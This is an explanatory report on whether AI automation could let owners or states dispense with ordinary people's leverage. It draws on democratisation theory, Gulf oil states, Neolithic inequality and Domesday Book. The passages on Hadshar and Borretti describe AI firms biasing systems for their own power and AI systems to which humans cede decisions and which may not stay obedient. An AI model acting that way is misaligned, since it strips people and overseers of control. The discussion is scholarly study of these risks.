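Universal basic capital reaches those people, but some will sell their shares if they are allowed to, and ownership can become concentrated again. If sales are banned, people can't use the shares in an emergency, and the shares amount to an income with voting rights. A sovereign fund avoids the problem of sales, but its dividends continue only as long as whoever controls the state chooses to pay them.

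## Whether owners of AI would still depend on other people

Until now, anyone who controlled a state or a great fortune has depended on many other people. Landlords needed tenants, kings needed soldiers and tax collectors, and factory owners needed workers. These people could refuse to cooperate by striking, deserting, emigrating, hiding their grain or revolting. Wealth alone was never enough to entrench an elite, because it also had to offer these people enough to make refusal unattractive. If machines could do the work, the policing and the fighting, their owners might no longer need to make such offers.

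### Votes as a concession

Acemoglu and Robinson set out the standard economic model of this bargain in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They argue that 19th-century elites gave poorer people the vote out of fear of revolution, even though the new voters would predictably use it to tax them.

An elite that fears revolution could hand out money instead of extending the vote, and so keep its power. But people who are dangerous when a war or a slump has brought them onto the streets are much less dangerous a year later. They know the elite will then stop paying, so they may prefer to revolt while they can. The vote solves this problem because it lets poor people set taxes in the quiet years too.

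Two numbers determine how bad the problem is. Let *q* be the chance that a threat exists in any given year, and *β* the value that people put on next year's money relative to this year's. Suppose the elite keeps power but pays as much as it can whenever there is a threat. The poor then get this fraction of what they would gain from democracy:

1 − *β* × (1 − *q*)

If *β* is 0.95, the fraction is about 15% when a threat appears one year in ten and about 90% when it appears nine years in ten. An elite that expects a well-organised working class to threaten it again next year can make believable promises, so the workers may get money instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state in the 19th century but became a full democracy only in 1919.

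Their best evidence comes from Britain, where Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831 after two decades of riots. He told Parliament that he opposed universal suffrage and wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". His bill became law in 1832 and raised the electorate to 813,000 in a country of about 24 million. In 1867, after a slump and riots in Hyde Park, Parliament increased the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes then rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. In Sweden, the upper classes accepted electoral reform in November 1918, after the revolution in Russia and during the one in Germany.

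A rival explanation is that party leaders extended the vote to win new supporters. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that Disraeli's Conservatives passed the 1867 reform and then lost the next election. The reform increased the number of voters by 145% in the towns, where the party was weak, and by only 45% in the counties, where it was strong. They admit that Disraeli may still have hoped to win, but this evidence makes vote-seeking a poor explanation. They also accept that changing values mostly explain why British women got the vote. This exception is important because it means people can sometimes gain political rights without being able to threaten a revolution. Votes for women may have been easier to grant because they didn't threaten the rich with much higher taxes.

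The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded the two men a share of that year's economics prize, emphasises that the same problem keeps bad institutions in place. A ruler's promise of reform isn't credible if the ruler can break it later. If an AI company's owners promised everyone an income for ever, people would have the same reason to doubt them.

### What automation would take away

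Garfinkel (2021), in *Is Democracy a Fad?*, applies Acemoglu and Robinson's ideas to automation. He begins by noting that nearly all states were dictatorships for about 5,000 years, and that democracy has been spreading for only about 200. Many trends have lasted that long and then reversed, including witch burning in Europe.

On this account, industrialisation made elites fear democracy less, while giving them more reason to fear the consequences of refusing it. Voters can divide up a landed estate fairly easily, but dividing up a car factory would probably wreck it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also benefit from public schools, because they need educated workers. Refusing democracy became riskier because cities made it easier for crowds to gather, and mass armies gave commoners weapons and the power to refuse to serve.

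Full automation would undo most of this. Strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing. If machines could also suppress protests, revolts would be much less frightening. Owners would not benefit from schools, and a huge class of people living on welfare would have good reason to vote for radical redistribution. Garfinkel suggests that we live in a period between industrialisation and automation when conditions happen to suit democracy. He puts the odds that democracy will be substantially less common in a thousand years at about four in five. A commenter would have stayed closer to even odds, because nobody has counted how many 200-year-old trends last.

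However, if owners can avoid taxes by moving their factories abroad, they will have less to fear from elections.

Laine makes a similar case about states in an essay on capital after AGI. For the past two centuries, a government that wanted a strong country has needed skilled workers, scientists and a prosperous middle class, so it had selfish reasons to educate people and leave them fairly free. Feudal lords gained more by taking as much as they could from their peasants. After full automation, neither approach would be worthwhile, and a state competing with other states would do better to spend its money on more machines. Laine thinks democratic values could survive this, but that people should secure them while they still have leverage. Only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy, so most people would enter this period with much weaker protection.

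Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that the power to strike could pass from workers to AI companies, which could shut down a country's economy by cutting off access if they supplied most of its mental work. He also mentions Japan's samurai, an elite that lost its position much as workers might. They were superb swordsmen, but after 1868 they were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. In Carvalho's scenario, elites see no reason to fund schools or a basic income. He considers this catastrophe unlikely but thinks governments should prepare for it.

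The arguments are much weaker if automation is only nearly complete. Suppose machines do 99% of the work, but a few thousand technicians still have to keep the power stations and data centres running. Those technicians could bring down the economy within hours. The owners would have to keep them happy, but could do so by making them rich, which would leave everyone else no better off. The number of people with leverage over the owners could therefore become very small long before it reached zero.

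### Losing power while elections continue

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. She does not expect the United States to take away anyone's vote. In her scenario, small groups inside the parties choose the candidates using AI systems that large technology companies supply and bias in their own favour. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete over who will pay the most generous benefits. People get richer and are mostly content, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, national investment and what information people see.

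Hadshar thinks that three processes would reinforce one another: deliberate grabs for power, the loss of people's economic value, and a decline in their ability to understand what is going on. Losing economic value makes people less able to resist, and understanding less makes them less likely to try. She also points out that many projects fail today because they need too many willing people. Someone who wants to run a coup, or a company the size of Amazon, has to recruit and coordinate thousands of others, some of whom will object. With AI, a small group could get more labour by buying more computing power.

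Almost everyone would lose from this, including many people who are now powerful. Hadshar argues that they might still fail to stop it, partly because they may not notice in time and partly because people haven't always coordinated well against such dangers before. She concedes that AI might also help the majority to organise, and says the situation isn't hopeless. But some obvious remedies reduce one risk and increase another. Strict government control of AI companies, for example, makes a company less likely to stage a coup but the government more likely to abuse its power.

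Her scenario would be very hard to put a date on, because wealth would turn into influence without a new constitution, a banned party or even a lost election.

*AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024), a summary of their article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes a process that could start well before full automation. If AI increases inequality, the rich gain influence, corruption grows and disappointed voters turn to populists. A weaker democracy then does less to reduce inequality, which weakens democracy further. Bell and Korinek fear that a sudden loss of jobs could speed up this cycle until much larger income gaps and little say for ordinary citizens become normal. To prevent this, they propose stronger unions, tax rules that don't favour machines over workers, antitrust enforcement and limits on the political influence of wealth.

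Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is less worried about rich democracies, where faster growth and capable governments may soften the effects. Growth would help governments pay for a response, but Garfinkel and Laine ask whether they would still want to respond, and Boix assumes that they would.

### Whether owners need customers

A common objection is that companies need people who can afford their products. Henry Ford is supposed to have paid high wages so that his workers could buy cars. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, tests this idea with a model that assumes the owners hold all the political power. He defends this assumption as "a reasonable representation of true power in modern societies". It lets him ask whether owners would ever share their profits out of self-interest.

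Everybody in the model buys goods in the same order, necessities first and then luxuries as far as their income allows. Anyone can make any good by an old method that uses a lot of unskilled labour. One owner per good also has a modern method, which needs less unskilled labour but a fixed number of skilled staff, so it is profitable only if enough people buy the good. AI then replaces all the skilled staff, which saves every owner money but eliminates the middle class that bought the luxuries.

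The government can tax profits and give everyone an equal payment. For example, suppose that each worker earns $100 from unskilled work, and that every good sells for $1 and costs 50 cents to make by the modern method. The model then gives these results:

| Tax on profits | Goods each worker can buy | Profit per good after tax | Total profit per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50 cents | $50 |
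| 33% | 120 | 33 cents | $40 |
| 50% | 133 | 25 cents | $33 |
| 100% | 200 | nothing | nothing |

The owners of the first 100 goods want no tax, since everyone buys their products anyway. The owner of the 120th good wants a tax of exactly a third, because nobody could afford that good if the tax were lower. The outcome depends on how the owners settle this disagreement.

If a single luxury producer sets policy, the result is AI plus a basic income, as long as the government can collect a high enough tax. If it can't, the producer may prefer to block AI and preserve the middle class. If owners instead compete by paying politicians, the policy with the highest total profit for owners wins, which in the table is a tax of zero. The producers of necessities outbid the others, people receive no basic income, and many luxury producers go out of business even though owners control the government.

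There are two exceptions. If the producers of necessities expect popular pressure to force a high tax on them once AI arrives, they will pay to keep AI out. And if owners value being in business for its own sake, the luxury producers may pay enough to block AI.

The model doesn't describe full automation, because its workers still earn wages for unskilled work. If those wages fell to zero, workers would have nothing to spend, so the government couldn't support them by taxing the profits from sales to them. Owners could still sell to one another and to the state, but Saint-Paul leaves out owners' spending because there are so few owners. With fully automated factories, that spending could be most of the economy. As the table shows, owners as a group make less money when they have to fund their own customers, so the need for customers gives ordinary people little protection.

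### Kuwait and Qatar after oil

No state has yet managed without people's work, but oil has given some governments a large income that doesn't depend on that work. Political scientists call countries like this rentier states. Kuwait is the most useful case, because it had a strong merchant class before it had oil.

The families that settled Kuwait in the early 18th century lived by pearling, shipping and trade. According to Nosova's thesis on Kuwait's merchant elite, they chose the Al Sabah family to handle politics and security. Some historians think the settlers chose this family because it was the poorest and had no business to neglect. The rulers relied on taxing the merchants, who could resist. Mubarak, who ruled until 1915, imposed unpopular taxes, and his successor had to repeal some of them, according to Fanack's *Mubarak Al-Sabah and the British Protectorate, 1896-1950*.

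| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1934 | The ruler, Sheikh Ahmad, grants an oil concession and gains a regular income besides taxes on merchants |
| July 1938 | Ahmad accepts an elected council led by merchants |
| March 1939 | Ahmad dissolves the council for good |
| 1946 | Oil exports begin |
| 1950s | The ruler replaces his merchant allies with relatives and a wider popular following |
| 1974 | Annual oil revenue passes 2 billion dinars, up from about 270 million in the late 1960s |
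| 1976 | The ruler suspends parliament |

Crystal (1990), in *State formation and oil*, the opening chapter of *Oil and Politics in the Gulf*, describes the result as a trade in which the merchants gave up formal power for wealth. They withdrew from politics, and the rulers let them get rich on the state's oil money. A later chapter, *Kuwait on the eve of oil*, presents the merchants of the 1930s as much like rising middle classes elsewhere, with influence that peaked just as oil arrived. They lost their council within five years of the concession. After exports began, the ruler took roughly another decade to replace them as allies.

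*Rentier Fiscal Crisis and Regime Stability* (Moore 2002) describes how the trade worked. The state bought land from merchants at generous prices and set up companies with them, and the ruling family agreed to stay out of business. The state also cultivated rivals to the merchants, including tribal politicians, newer businessmen and Islamists. The old merchants' bloc fell from around 20 members of parliament to 14 in the 1975 election, and a year later there was no parliament.

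The merchants recovered some influence when the state needed them again. Oil revenue fell in the early 1980s, and in 1982 an informal stock market crashed, leaving debts of about $92 billion that officials did not know how to settle. The merchants' chamber of commerce had the staff and the trust of the debtors, so the prime minister put one of its leaders in charge of the settlement. By 1985 the chamber was choosing seven of the ten independent members of the state's economic planning council. This is good evidence for the leverage argument, because the merchants' influence fell and rose with the ruler's need for them.

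Nosova disputes that the merchants really withdrew from politics. Many of their families kept running for parliament, and in 1989 merchants led the movement to restore it. After 2011 they mostly sided with the government against a new opposition that threatened their privileges. Her account suggests that oil changed what the merchants wanted from politics more than it drove them out.

Things other than oil weakened them too. The pearl trade, which had employed most Kuwaitis, was collapsing in the 1930s. Britain had favoured a council to advise Ahmad, but went back to supporting him when the council began to take an interest in oil, according to Qatar Digital Library's *Kuwait's Majlis Movement*. A British official wrote at the end of 1938 that the new balance of power "suits us".

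Crystal finds the same trade of wealth for power in Qatar, where the merchants had been weaker. Qatar's ruler granted an oil concession in 1935, and oil exports began in 1949. The country held its first national legislative election only in 2021 and abolished such elections by referendum in 2024.

Even with their own money, Gulf rulers needed people they could rely on. Michael Herb's *All in the Family* (1999) argues that these monarchies also survived because rulers gave the main ministries to their relatives, who then had a stake in the dynasty and could replace a failing ruler without bringing down the monarchy. Kings in Egypt, Iraq and Libya had kept their relatives out of such posts, and army officers overthrew them. In Kuwait, the ruler early in the 20th century kept his relatives and even his sons away from power. Crystal's *Kuwait after oil* (1990) traces how the family became a governing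 institution in the 1950s.

The Gulf cases also count against the most pessimistic predictions. Kuwait's rulers needed no taxes and little work from their citizens, but still spent lavishly on them. By the mid-1970s more than three-quarters of working citizens had government jobs. The rulers wanted popular support against the merchants and other rivals, and could easily afford the spending. A ruler with robot police might have less reason to seek that support.

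Foreigners did most of the other work, and by 1977 only 12% of Kuwait's private-sector workers were Kuwaiti. The economy depended heavily on the foreign workers, but they had no vote, and the state could deport anyone who made trouble. Workers who are needed as a group evidently have little power if an employer can replace them one at a time.

### Norway, and whether oil causes autocracy

Norway became rich from oil without becoming any less democratic. It adopted a constitution with an elected parliament in 1814, made governments answerable to parliament in 1884, and gave all men the vote in 1898 and all women in 1913. Drillers found the first large oil field in 1969 and began production in 1971. By then strong parties, unions and courts had existed for generations, and Norwegians used them to keep control of the oil money. Parliament created a national oil fund in 1990, which is now worth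 far more than the country's annual income.

Norway was already a working democracy when it found oil, which may help explain why its democracy survived the windfall. Its government also continued to depend on its people. Ordinary taxes still pay for most of its budget, and Norwegians still staff its hospitals, companies and army. Norway therefore shows that voters can control a great deal of new wealth while they have this leverage, but not that they could keep control after losing it.

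Political scientists have argued for decades over whether oil causes autocracy. Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and reported in 2001 that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and religion. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effects of oil with other lasting differences between countries. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that relying more on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that foreign companies had taken most of the profits until the 1970s, so in their view oil began to strengthen dictators only after governments nationalised it.

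If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effects of the money depend on who receives it. That fits Kuwait, where the concession paid the ruler directly. Ownership of AI would then matter more than the size of the AI economy. A fund controlled by citizens could affect politics very differently from the same income controlled by a president or a few shareholders.

Moore criticises a related theory, which predicted that oil states would decay when prices fell because they had built everything around oil. Prices stayed low for most of the 1980s and 1990s, yet none of the Gulf monarchies collapsed. He argues that the merchants' chamber of commerce was decisive in Kuwait because it had been independent since before the boom and had never depended on the state for funds. Oil clearly changed the balance of power in the Gulf, but organisations that existed before the boom affected how far it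 shifted.

### How long votes and laws could last

Most people in rich democracies would already have political rights when the economy became automated. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model those rights would be permanent, but only because the model assumes that nobody can take back the vote. They argue that once parties have formed, it is hard to exclude anyone. Their own historical account includes a counterexample in France, which introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848. In 1850, after the crowds had gone home, parliament took the vote away from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon's coup followed in 1851.

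The French had been voting for only about two years. Older rights seem harder to take away, partly because judges, officials and soldiers have spent their careers taking them for granted. Those people would have to cooperate in abolishing elections, and many would refuse. But they would lose that leverage if machines did their jobs. Kuwait's parliament never had this kind of protection, and the country's rulers suspended it again in 1986 and 2024.

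Trammell and Patel argue that power can rest on the ability to disrupt as well as the ability to produce. People who make nothing can still block roads, sabotage power lines or storm a parliament. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor threaten to seize the country's capital rather than to strike, and their threat is stronger when more of that capital would survive the fighting. Skills and know-how are hard to seize, but a robot factory might work just as well for its new owners. So automating production, on its own, could make a revolution more tempting and the rich more willing to compromise.

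Automated policing would reverse this. If machines could easily stop every riot, the crowd could not threaten the elite, and the elite in the model would concede nothing. The order in which machines take over jobs could therefore matter a lot. Citizens would have much more bargaining power if factories were automated decades before armies than if armies came first.

Stable control of an automated army would also remove one of the usual ways bad regimes end. Hadshar notes that Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies and that the Soviet Union lost out in competition with richer rivals, but a single dominant power would have no rivals. Several powers might also use AI to enforce permanent agreements dividing up the world, if that proves technically possible.

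### Whether the owners would lose control too

Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that if people without useful work have no leverage, then neither do shareholders. Once machines manage the companies, fight the wars and do the research, the owners contribute nothing and have only a legal claim to the profits, which they rely on the state to enforce.

Borretti imagines a war in which the government wants to requisition the owners' factories. The owners sue, and the government arrests them and takes their shares. Today a state that did this would suffer for it later, because entrepreneurs and engineers work less hard when they expect to be robbed. But AI systems that simply do as they're told would keep working for the new owner. Borretti acknowledges that his argument depends on his view that "the rich just don't have that much political power".

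Kuwait's history partly supports his argument. Its merchants were the richest people in the country, and they lost much of their influence once the ruler had his own oil income. But instead of taking their property, he paid them to stay out of politics, which was cheap compared with that income and safer than a fight. A government with an automated economy might make the same choice. The owners might also take over the government before it had any reason to turn on them, leaving no separate state to expropriate them.

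Borretti argues that the officials who control the state would be the next to lose power, because people would be the slowest part of any government that used AI. In a war, machines could plan a counter-attack before the president was awake, so states that left decisions to machines would defeat states that didn't. Leaders would keep approving plans they couldn't really judge, and eventually their approval would be a formality. He thinks this would happen even if the machines remained obedient, and he doubts that they would.

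The argument about owners seems stronger insofar as it assumes only that people without useful work have no leverage. The argument about officials also requires intense rivalry between states. Countries that trusted one another, or had agreed to keep people in charge of their weapons, could accept being slower, and a single world power could be slower still. An elite without rivals would therefore have the best chance of keeping control of its machines, and Hadshar expects that kind of elite to be the hardest to remove.

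## The first hereditary elites after the start of farming

Farming is the oldest known case of a new technology leading to a new elite, and by far the slowest. In most regions, more than a thousand years passed after farming became common before some households were clearly much richer than their neighbours. Farming made these elites possible, but something else must have determined when they appeared, and archaeologists and economists disagree about what.

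### Inferring wealth from houses

The first farmers left no written records, so archaeologists estimate inequality from the sizes of their houses. They take a settlement where at least five houses stood at about the same time, measure each one's floor area, and calculate the Gini coefficient. For example, if five houses have floor areas of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 square metres, the average difference between two houses is 20 square metres and the average area is 60, so the Gini is 20 / (2 × 60), or about 0.17. If nine houses have 50 square metres each and a tenth has 300, the Gini is about 0.33.

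*Greater Post-Neolithic Wealth Disparities in Eurasia than in North and Mesoamerica* (Kohler, Smith and colleagues, 2017) checks the method against written records from Babylonia. Excavated houses there had a Gini coefficient of 0.40. House sizes in texts from the same period gave 0.46, and house prices gave 0.38 in one city and 0.41 in another.

Measuring inequality by house size probably understates it. Direct measurements of wealth in eight recent farming societies gave an average Gini of 0.44, while the houses of ancient farmers gave a median of 0.35. Archaeologists have trouble identifying the housing of enslaved people, and a Gini for one village doesn't capture differences in wealth between villages. Small differences in house size are also hard to interpret, because some families have more children or keep animals indoors. Floor areas also don't show who lived in a house, which is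 the biggest limitation for dating an elite. A village could have one large house for 300 years without the same family owning it throughout.

### How long inequality took to grow

The 2017 study covered 63 sites or groups of sites. The median Gini coefficient was 0.17 for hunter-gatherers, 0.27 for small-scale gardeners and 0.35 for farmers. Inequality grew similarly in Eurasia and the Americas for about 2,500 years after crops arrived. It then kept growing in Eurasia but levelled off or fell in North America and Mesoamerica.

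Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample of 1,173 sites and 47,019 houses in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*. They dated each site relative to when farming became common in its area.

| Years since farming became common | Sites | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or without it | 121 | 0.22 |
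| 0–1,500 | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500–3,000 | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000–4,500 | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 | 103 | 0.37 |

They estimate the worldwide lag at about 1,500 years, with Asia somewhat earlier and Europe somewhat later. However, the rows cover different places, so part of the rise may come from changes in the sample. Nearly a third of the sites in the third row are in Central Mexico, and about two-thirds of those in the fourth are in Britain.

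A plausible explanation for Europe's delay is that farmers arrived there as migrants, and for some 2,000 years young families could start a new village instead of competing for land in the old one. Large central settlements were rare until about 2,500 years after farming arrived, and inequality in them began to rise only then. In the Americas, the timing depends heavily on what counts as the start of farming. Kincaid, a settlement of the Mississippian culture in North America, had a Gini of 0.6 only about 250 years after farming became common by the study's definition, but people in the region had been growing other crops for much longer.

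Other researchers find longer delays. Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025), in *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, compared the 2,000 years before and after farming became common and detected no marked change in inequality. Bowles and Fochesato (2024), in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, put the delay in western Eurasia at four thousand years or more. They count from the beginning of farming rather than from when it became common, and they date the start of lasting large differences, leaving out temporary ones. Their figure therefore seems better for dating an enduring elite. The early date for Asia is weak evidence against it, because more than half the Asian sites in the 2025 sample are in Korea and Japan.

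### Wealth that children could inherit

Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2009), in *Intergenerational wealth transmission and the dynamics of inequality in small-scale societies*, argue that inequality depends on what parents can pass on to their children. They studied 21 populations and three kinds of wealth: material wealth such as land and livestock, embodied wealth such as strength and hunting skill, and relational wealth such as allies and exchange partners. Herders and small-scale farmers passed on a lot of wealth and were about as unequal as the most unequal industrial economies, or more so. Foragers and gardeners passed on much less and were about as equal as the most equal industrial economies.

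A simple model shows why inheritance has such a large effect. Suppose each generation adds some random luck to what it inherits, and let *b* be the intergenerational persistence rate. In the long run,

spread of wealth = spread from one generation's luck / √(1 − *b*²)

with wealth on a logarithmic scale. If luck alone would produce a Gini of 0.22, and wealth follows the usual bell curve on that scale, inheritance raises it to 0.23 when *b* is 0.2, to 0.28 when *b* is 0.6 and to 0.48 when *b* is 0.9.

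The model also implies that inequality should grow quickly. Starting from perfect equality, a society with a *b* of 0.9 would reach a Gini of about 0.46 in ten generations, or roughly 300 years. Slow compounding therefore can't explain a delay of 1,500 years, let alone 4,000. Either heritable property was unimportant for most of that time, or people stopped families from keeping it.

The theory predicts that inequality will follow whenever land or herds become the main form of wealth. Livestock alone don't seem to have been enough to produce it. Kerig and colleagues found no reliable increase in inequality after herding became common, and a slight fall in several regions.

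### Scarce land and ploughing animals

Bogaard, Fochesato and Bowles offered a reason for the delay in a 2019 article in *Antiquity*. Where land is plentiful and people work it by hand, a family's harvest depends on how many workers it has, because extra land is no use without extra people to weed it. But a family with trained oxen can cultivate a far larger area, so land eventually runs short and labour loses value relative to property, as it might under AI. Parents can pass land and oxen on to their children much more easily than strength or friendships.

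Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, tested this at 1,176 sites around the world. They used plant remains, animal bones, field systems, texts and later descriptions of the region to judge whether labour or land was the scarcer input. The average Gini was 0.239 at the 734 sites where labour was scarcer and 0.394 at the 442 where land was. Where labour was scarcer, inequality stayed at around 0.25 however long people had been farming. The theory predicts marked inequality once land becomes scarce, which could be early in a crowded valley and very late on an open plain.

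The plough alone is a poor predictor of inequality. Kerig and colleagues looked for a turning point around 3500 BCE, when ploughing spread in western Asia, and found no clear one. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* (Duffy, Wilkes and colleagues, 2025) covers a large plain in central Europe from about 6000 to 1000 BCE. The average Gini for houses was 0.21 in the earlier part of the period and 0.20 in the later, although farmers may have had ploughs from the fifth millennium BCE. Land there was probably seldom scarce, so this case suggests that ploughs alone were not enough to raise inequality, but it doesn't count against the argument about scarcity.

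Farmers in the Americas had no animals to pull ploughs. Some made land scarce and valuable by terracing, draining or irrigating it, but Bogaard and colleagues find that these systems were less durable than those that used plough animals. The researchers also accept that inequality may have helped to create the scarcity. Households with many helpers could improve more land, then take over the plots of neighbours who fell into debt.

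Military technology also mattered. The 2017 study argues that mounted warriors, who appeared in Eurasia shortly after the 3,000-year mark, built themselves large houses and conquered much larger territories. In the 2025 data, horse riding is associated with more inequality and iron smelting with less. One possible reason for the iron result is that iron weapons were cheap enough to arm many more people, who then gained bargaining power. Garfinkel makes a similar argument about mass armies and democracy.

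### Grain that rulers could seize

*The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) argues that hierarchy depended on whether anyone could take farmers' food. Farmers have to harvest cereals within a short period and store them for the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry the grain away. Cassava is harder to take because it can stay in the ground until somebody wants to eat it, and it rots soon after harvest. The paper rejects the traditional view that farming produced a surplus, which then supported rulers, because more food should have led to more people rather than a surplus, as it had among hunter-gatherers.

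Rulers could even create the surplus themselves. If they take grain from farmers who have none to spare, the population shrinks. The remaining farmers each have more land and produce more grain, and the rulers can keep taking the extra.

Mayshar and colleagues tested this partly with records of more than 1,200 pre-colonial societies. Those that relied on cereals had more levels of political hierarchy, while those that relied on roots and tubers resembled societies without farming. Because rulers might have forced people to grow grain, the researchers used the land's natural suitability for different crops to predict what people grew. They also found that after Columbus's voyages spread crops across the Atlantic, hierarchy increased where the new crops gave cereals a greater advantage over roots, but higher productivity in general had no such effect.

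On this theory, hierarchy should develop alongside dependence on stored grain, but people in western Eurasia grew cereals for thousands of years before lasting inequality appeared. The delay may be partly due to the fixed cost of keeping bandits away. In the model, a state can survive only if its taxes cover this cost, and small villages may not have produced enough. Still, the theory explains where states formed better than it explains when they formed.

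### Elites without farms, and farmers without elites

Some societies became unequal without farming. Fishing and foraging settlements on the northwest coast of North America had Gini coefficients of up to 0.38 between about 1000 BCE and 900 CE, and some fortified settlements in western Siberia may have been even more unequal around 6000 BCE. Such cases seem fairly recent in human history. The review chapter *Emergence of inequality* reports almost no sustained evidence of institutionalised inequality before about 12,000 years ago.

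Dow and Reed's *The Origins of Inequality* explains how an elite could form among either foragers or farmers. As the population grows, the people at the best sites, such as a good salmon river or wheat field, begin to keep outsiders away, and later let some of them in as commoners. In some cases, the elite only guards the land and lives entirely on food the commoners produce.

Many farmers avoided hierarchy for a very long time. At Çatalhöyük, a large early farming settlement in Anatolia, *But some were more equal than others* reports that inequality rose in the middle of the occupation and then fell, possibly because residents deliberately suppressed it. According to Bowles (2026), in *The Origin & Future of Economic Inequality*, early farmers suppressed inequality by eating in public, storing food communally, discouraging grand family burials and sometimes destroying productive property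 so that nobody could inherit it. In New Guinea, leaders whom anthropologists call "big men" gained prestige by giving away pigs and shells, so they kept little wealth.

People in the Carpathian Basin could also leave. Duffy and colleagues found that settlements lasted 398 years on average in the earlier part of the period they studied and 214 years in the later part, and they suggest that moving away was one way to escape would-be rulers. Some of these communities were organised enough to support an elite, since they dug nearly 30,000 cubic metres of ditches, but they show little sign of inequality. Ordinary villagers had the leverage that Garfinkel and Laine fear people will lose, because a chief without followers had nobody to work the land.

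Large populations did not make inequality inevitable. Teotihuacan, one of the biggest cities in ancient Mesoamerica, had a house-size Gini of only 0.12 around 400–500 CE. It had no huge royal palace, and archaeologists increasingly think that its people governed it collectively. Inequality could also fall. It was high at Cahokia, a large Mississippian town, but generally declined in the region after the town collapsed. *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years* contrasts this decline with southwest Asia, where conflict and inequality persisted together, and suggests that scarce land best explains the difference.

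### Dating the four stages

| Stage | Approximate date | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | About 1,500 years after farming became common worldwide; lasting in western Eurasia from around 3000 BCE | Whether the rich households were a new group |
| Conversion | In western Eurasia, probably around 3000 BCE, with the first proto-states | Records of who influenced decisions |
| Closure | Unknown | Rules of entry, or counts of new families |
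| Persistence | Inequality lasted about 400 years in Pueblo villages and about 5,000 in western Eurasia | Whether the same families stayed rich |

It isn't clear whether wealth or power came first. Kohler and colleagues find that houses were more unequal in large settlements than in small ones, by about 0.1 on the Gini scale, but they can't tell whether rich households created the large settlements or became rich because of them. Bowles and Fochesato argue that early states helped to make inequality last, so in western Eurasia people may have grown rich and turned their wealth into power at the same time.

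Scarce land suggests that the elite was closed to newcomers, who couldn't clear farms of their own once others had claimed all the good soil. But scarcity alone doesn't show whether newcomers could marry into a landowning family or buy land from one.

Persistence is the hardest stage to establish. *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest* (Kohler, Bird and colleagues, 2023) traces lasting differences in wealth and power among the Pueblo from the late 800s to the late 1200s CE, when people abandoned much of the region. That is more than a dozen generations, and the families at the top may have changed several times. Graves don't settle the question, because objects buried with the dead did not pass to their heirs. Even if families passed on 90% of their advantage each generation (*b* = 0.9), they would have kept only about a third of it after 300 years. Western Eurasia has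 probably had many different sets of rich families during its five thousand years of inequality.

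## England after 1066: a ruling class replaced in twenty years

William, Duke of Normandy, defeated King Harold at Hastings in October 1066 and became king at Christmas. In 1086 his officials recorded who held almost every estate and who had held it before the invasion. Very few of the large landholders were still English. Within twenty years, and mostly within ten, a new elite had formed by seizing land, but its members waited much longer for a secure right to leave that land to their children.

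### What Domesday Book recorded

William ordered the survey at Christmas 1085. His commissioners held sworn inquests in local courts and asked the same questions about each estate, or manor: who held it, how many ploughs, mills, free people and slaves it had, and what it was worth. They asked about three dates, according to The National Archives' *How to look for records of... Domesday Book*: Edward the Confessor's last day as king (5 January 1066), the day William granted the land to its new holder, and 1086. The survey left out London, Winchester and much of the far north. Officials gathered the information in under seven months, according to the University of Oxford's *Author of William the Conqueror’s ‘Medieval Big Data’ project revealed* (2025).

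The entries are very detailed. The one for Cosawes in Cornwall, quoted in Lewis (2025), lists the lord's 20 smallholders, 12 slaves, 20 unbroken mares, 13 pigs and 240 castrated rams. The manor was worth 40 shillings a year, down from 100 when William's half-brother received it. These values are estimates of the lord's income and mostly leave out what the peasants kept.

Landholders in Domesday Book are hard to identify because many share a name. The book lists about 29,000 pieces of property but only about 1,800 different personal names. *Domesday Book and the transformation of English landed society, 1066–86* (Baxter and Lewis, 2019) presents the first results of a project to identify every landholder. To decide whether estates listed under one name had the same owner, Baxter and Lewis consider how rare the name was, how far apart the estates lay, how large they were and who got them afterwards.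 If several estates were held under the same rare name and all passed to the same Norman, they probably had a single owner. Their database grades each identification from A (certain) to F (an informed guess).

These judgements can greatly change the estimate of a person's wealth. Historians used to credit Aki the Dane, a soldier in the royal household, with land worth £35 a year, but Baxter and Lewis put the figure at £120. Their totals are provisional, but the richest people are the easiest to identify, and Baxter and Lewis's figure for King Edward's land is within 1% of an earlier independent count.

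### Who held the land

In 1066 the king and the 20 richest landholders had 35% of England's landed wealth. In 1086 the king and the 14 richest tenants-in-chief (people who held land directly from him) had 49%.

But tenants-in-chief had granted about a third of their land to subtenants. Baxter and Lewis therefore also estimate what each person kept:

net holding = land held from the king − land granted to others + land held from other lords

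For example, Ralph de La Pommeraye, a baron in Devon, held land worth £102 from the king. He kept nearly £80 of it and granted the rest to his knights. He also held manors worth £16 from other lords, so his net income was about £95. The calculation assumes that subtenants kept all the income from their land, which makes wealth look somewhat more widely spread than it was.

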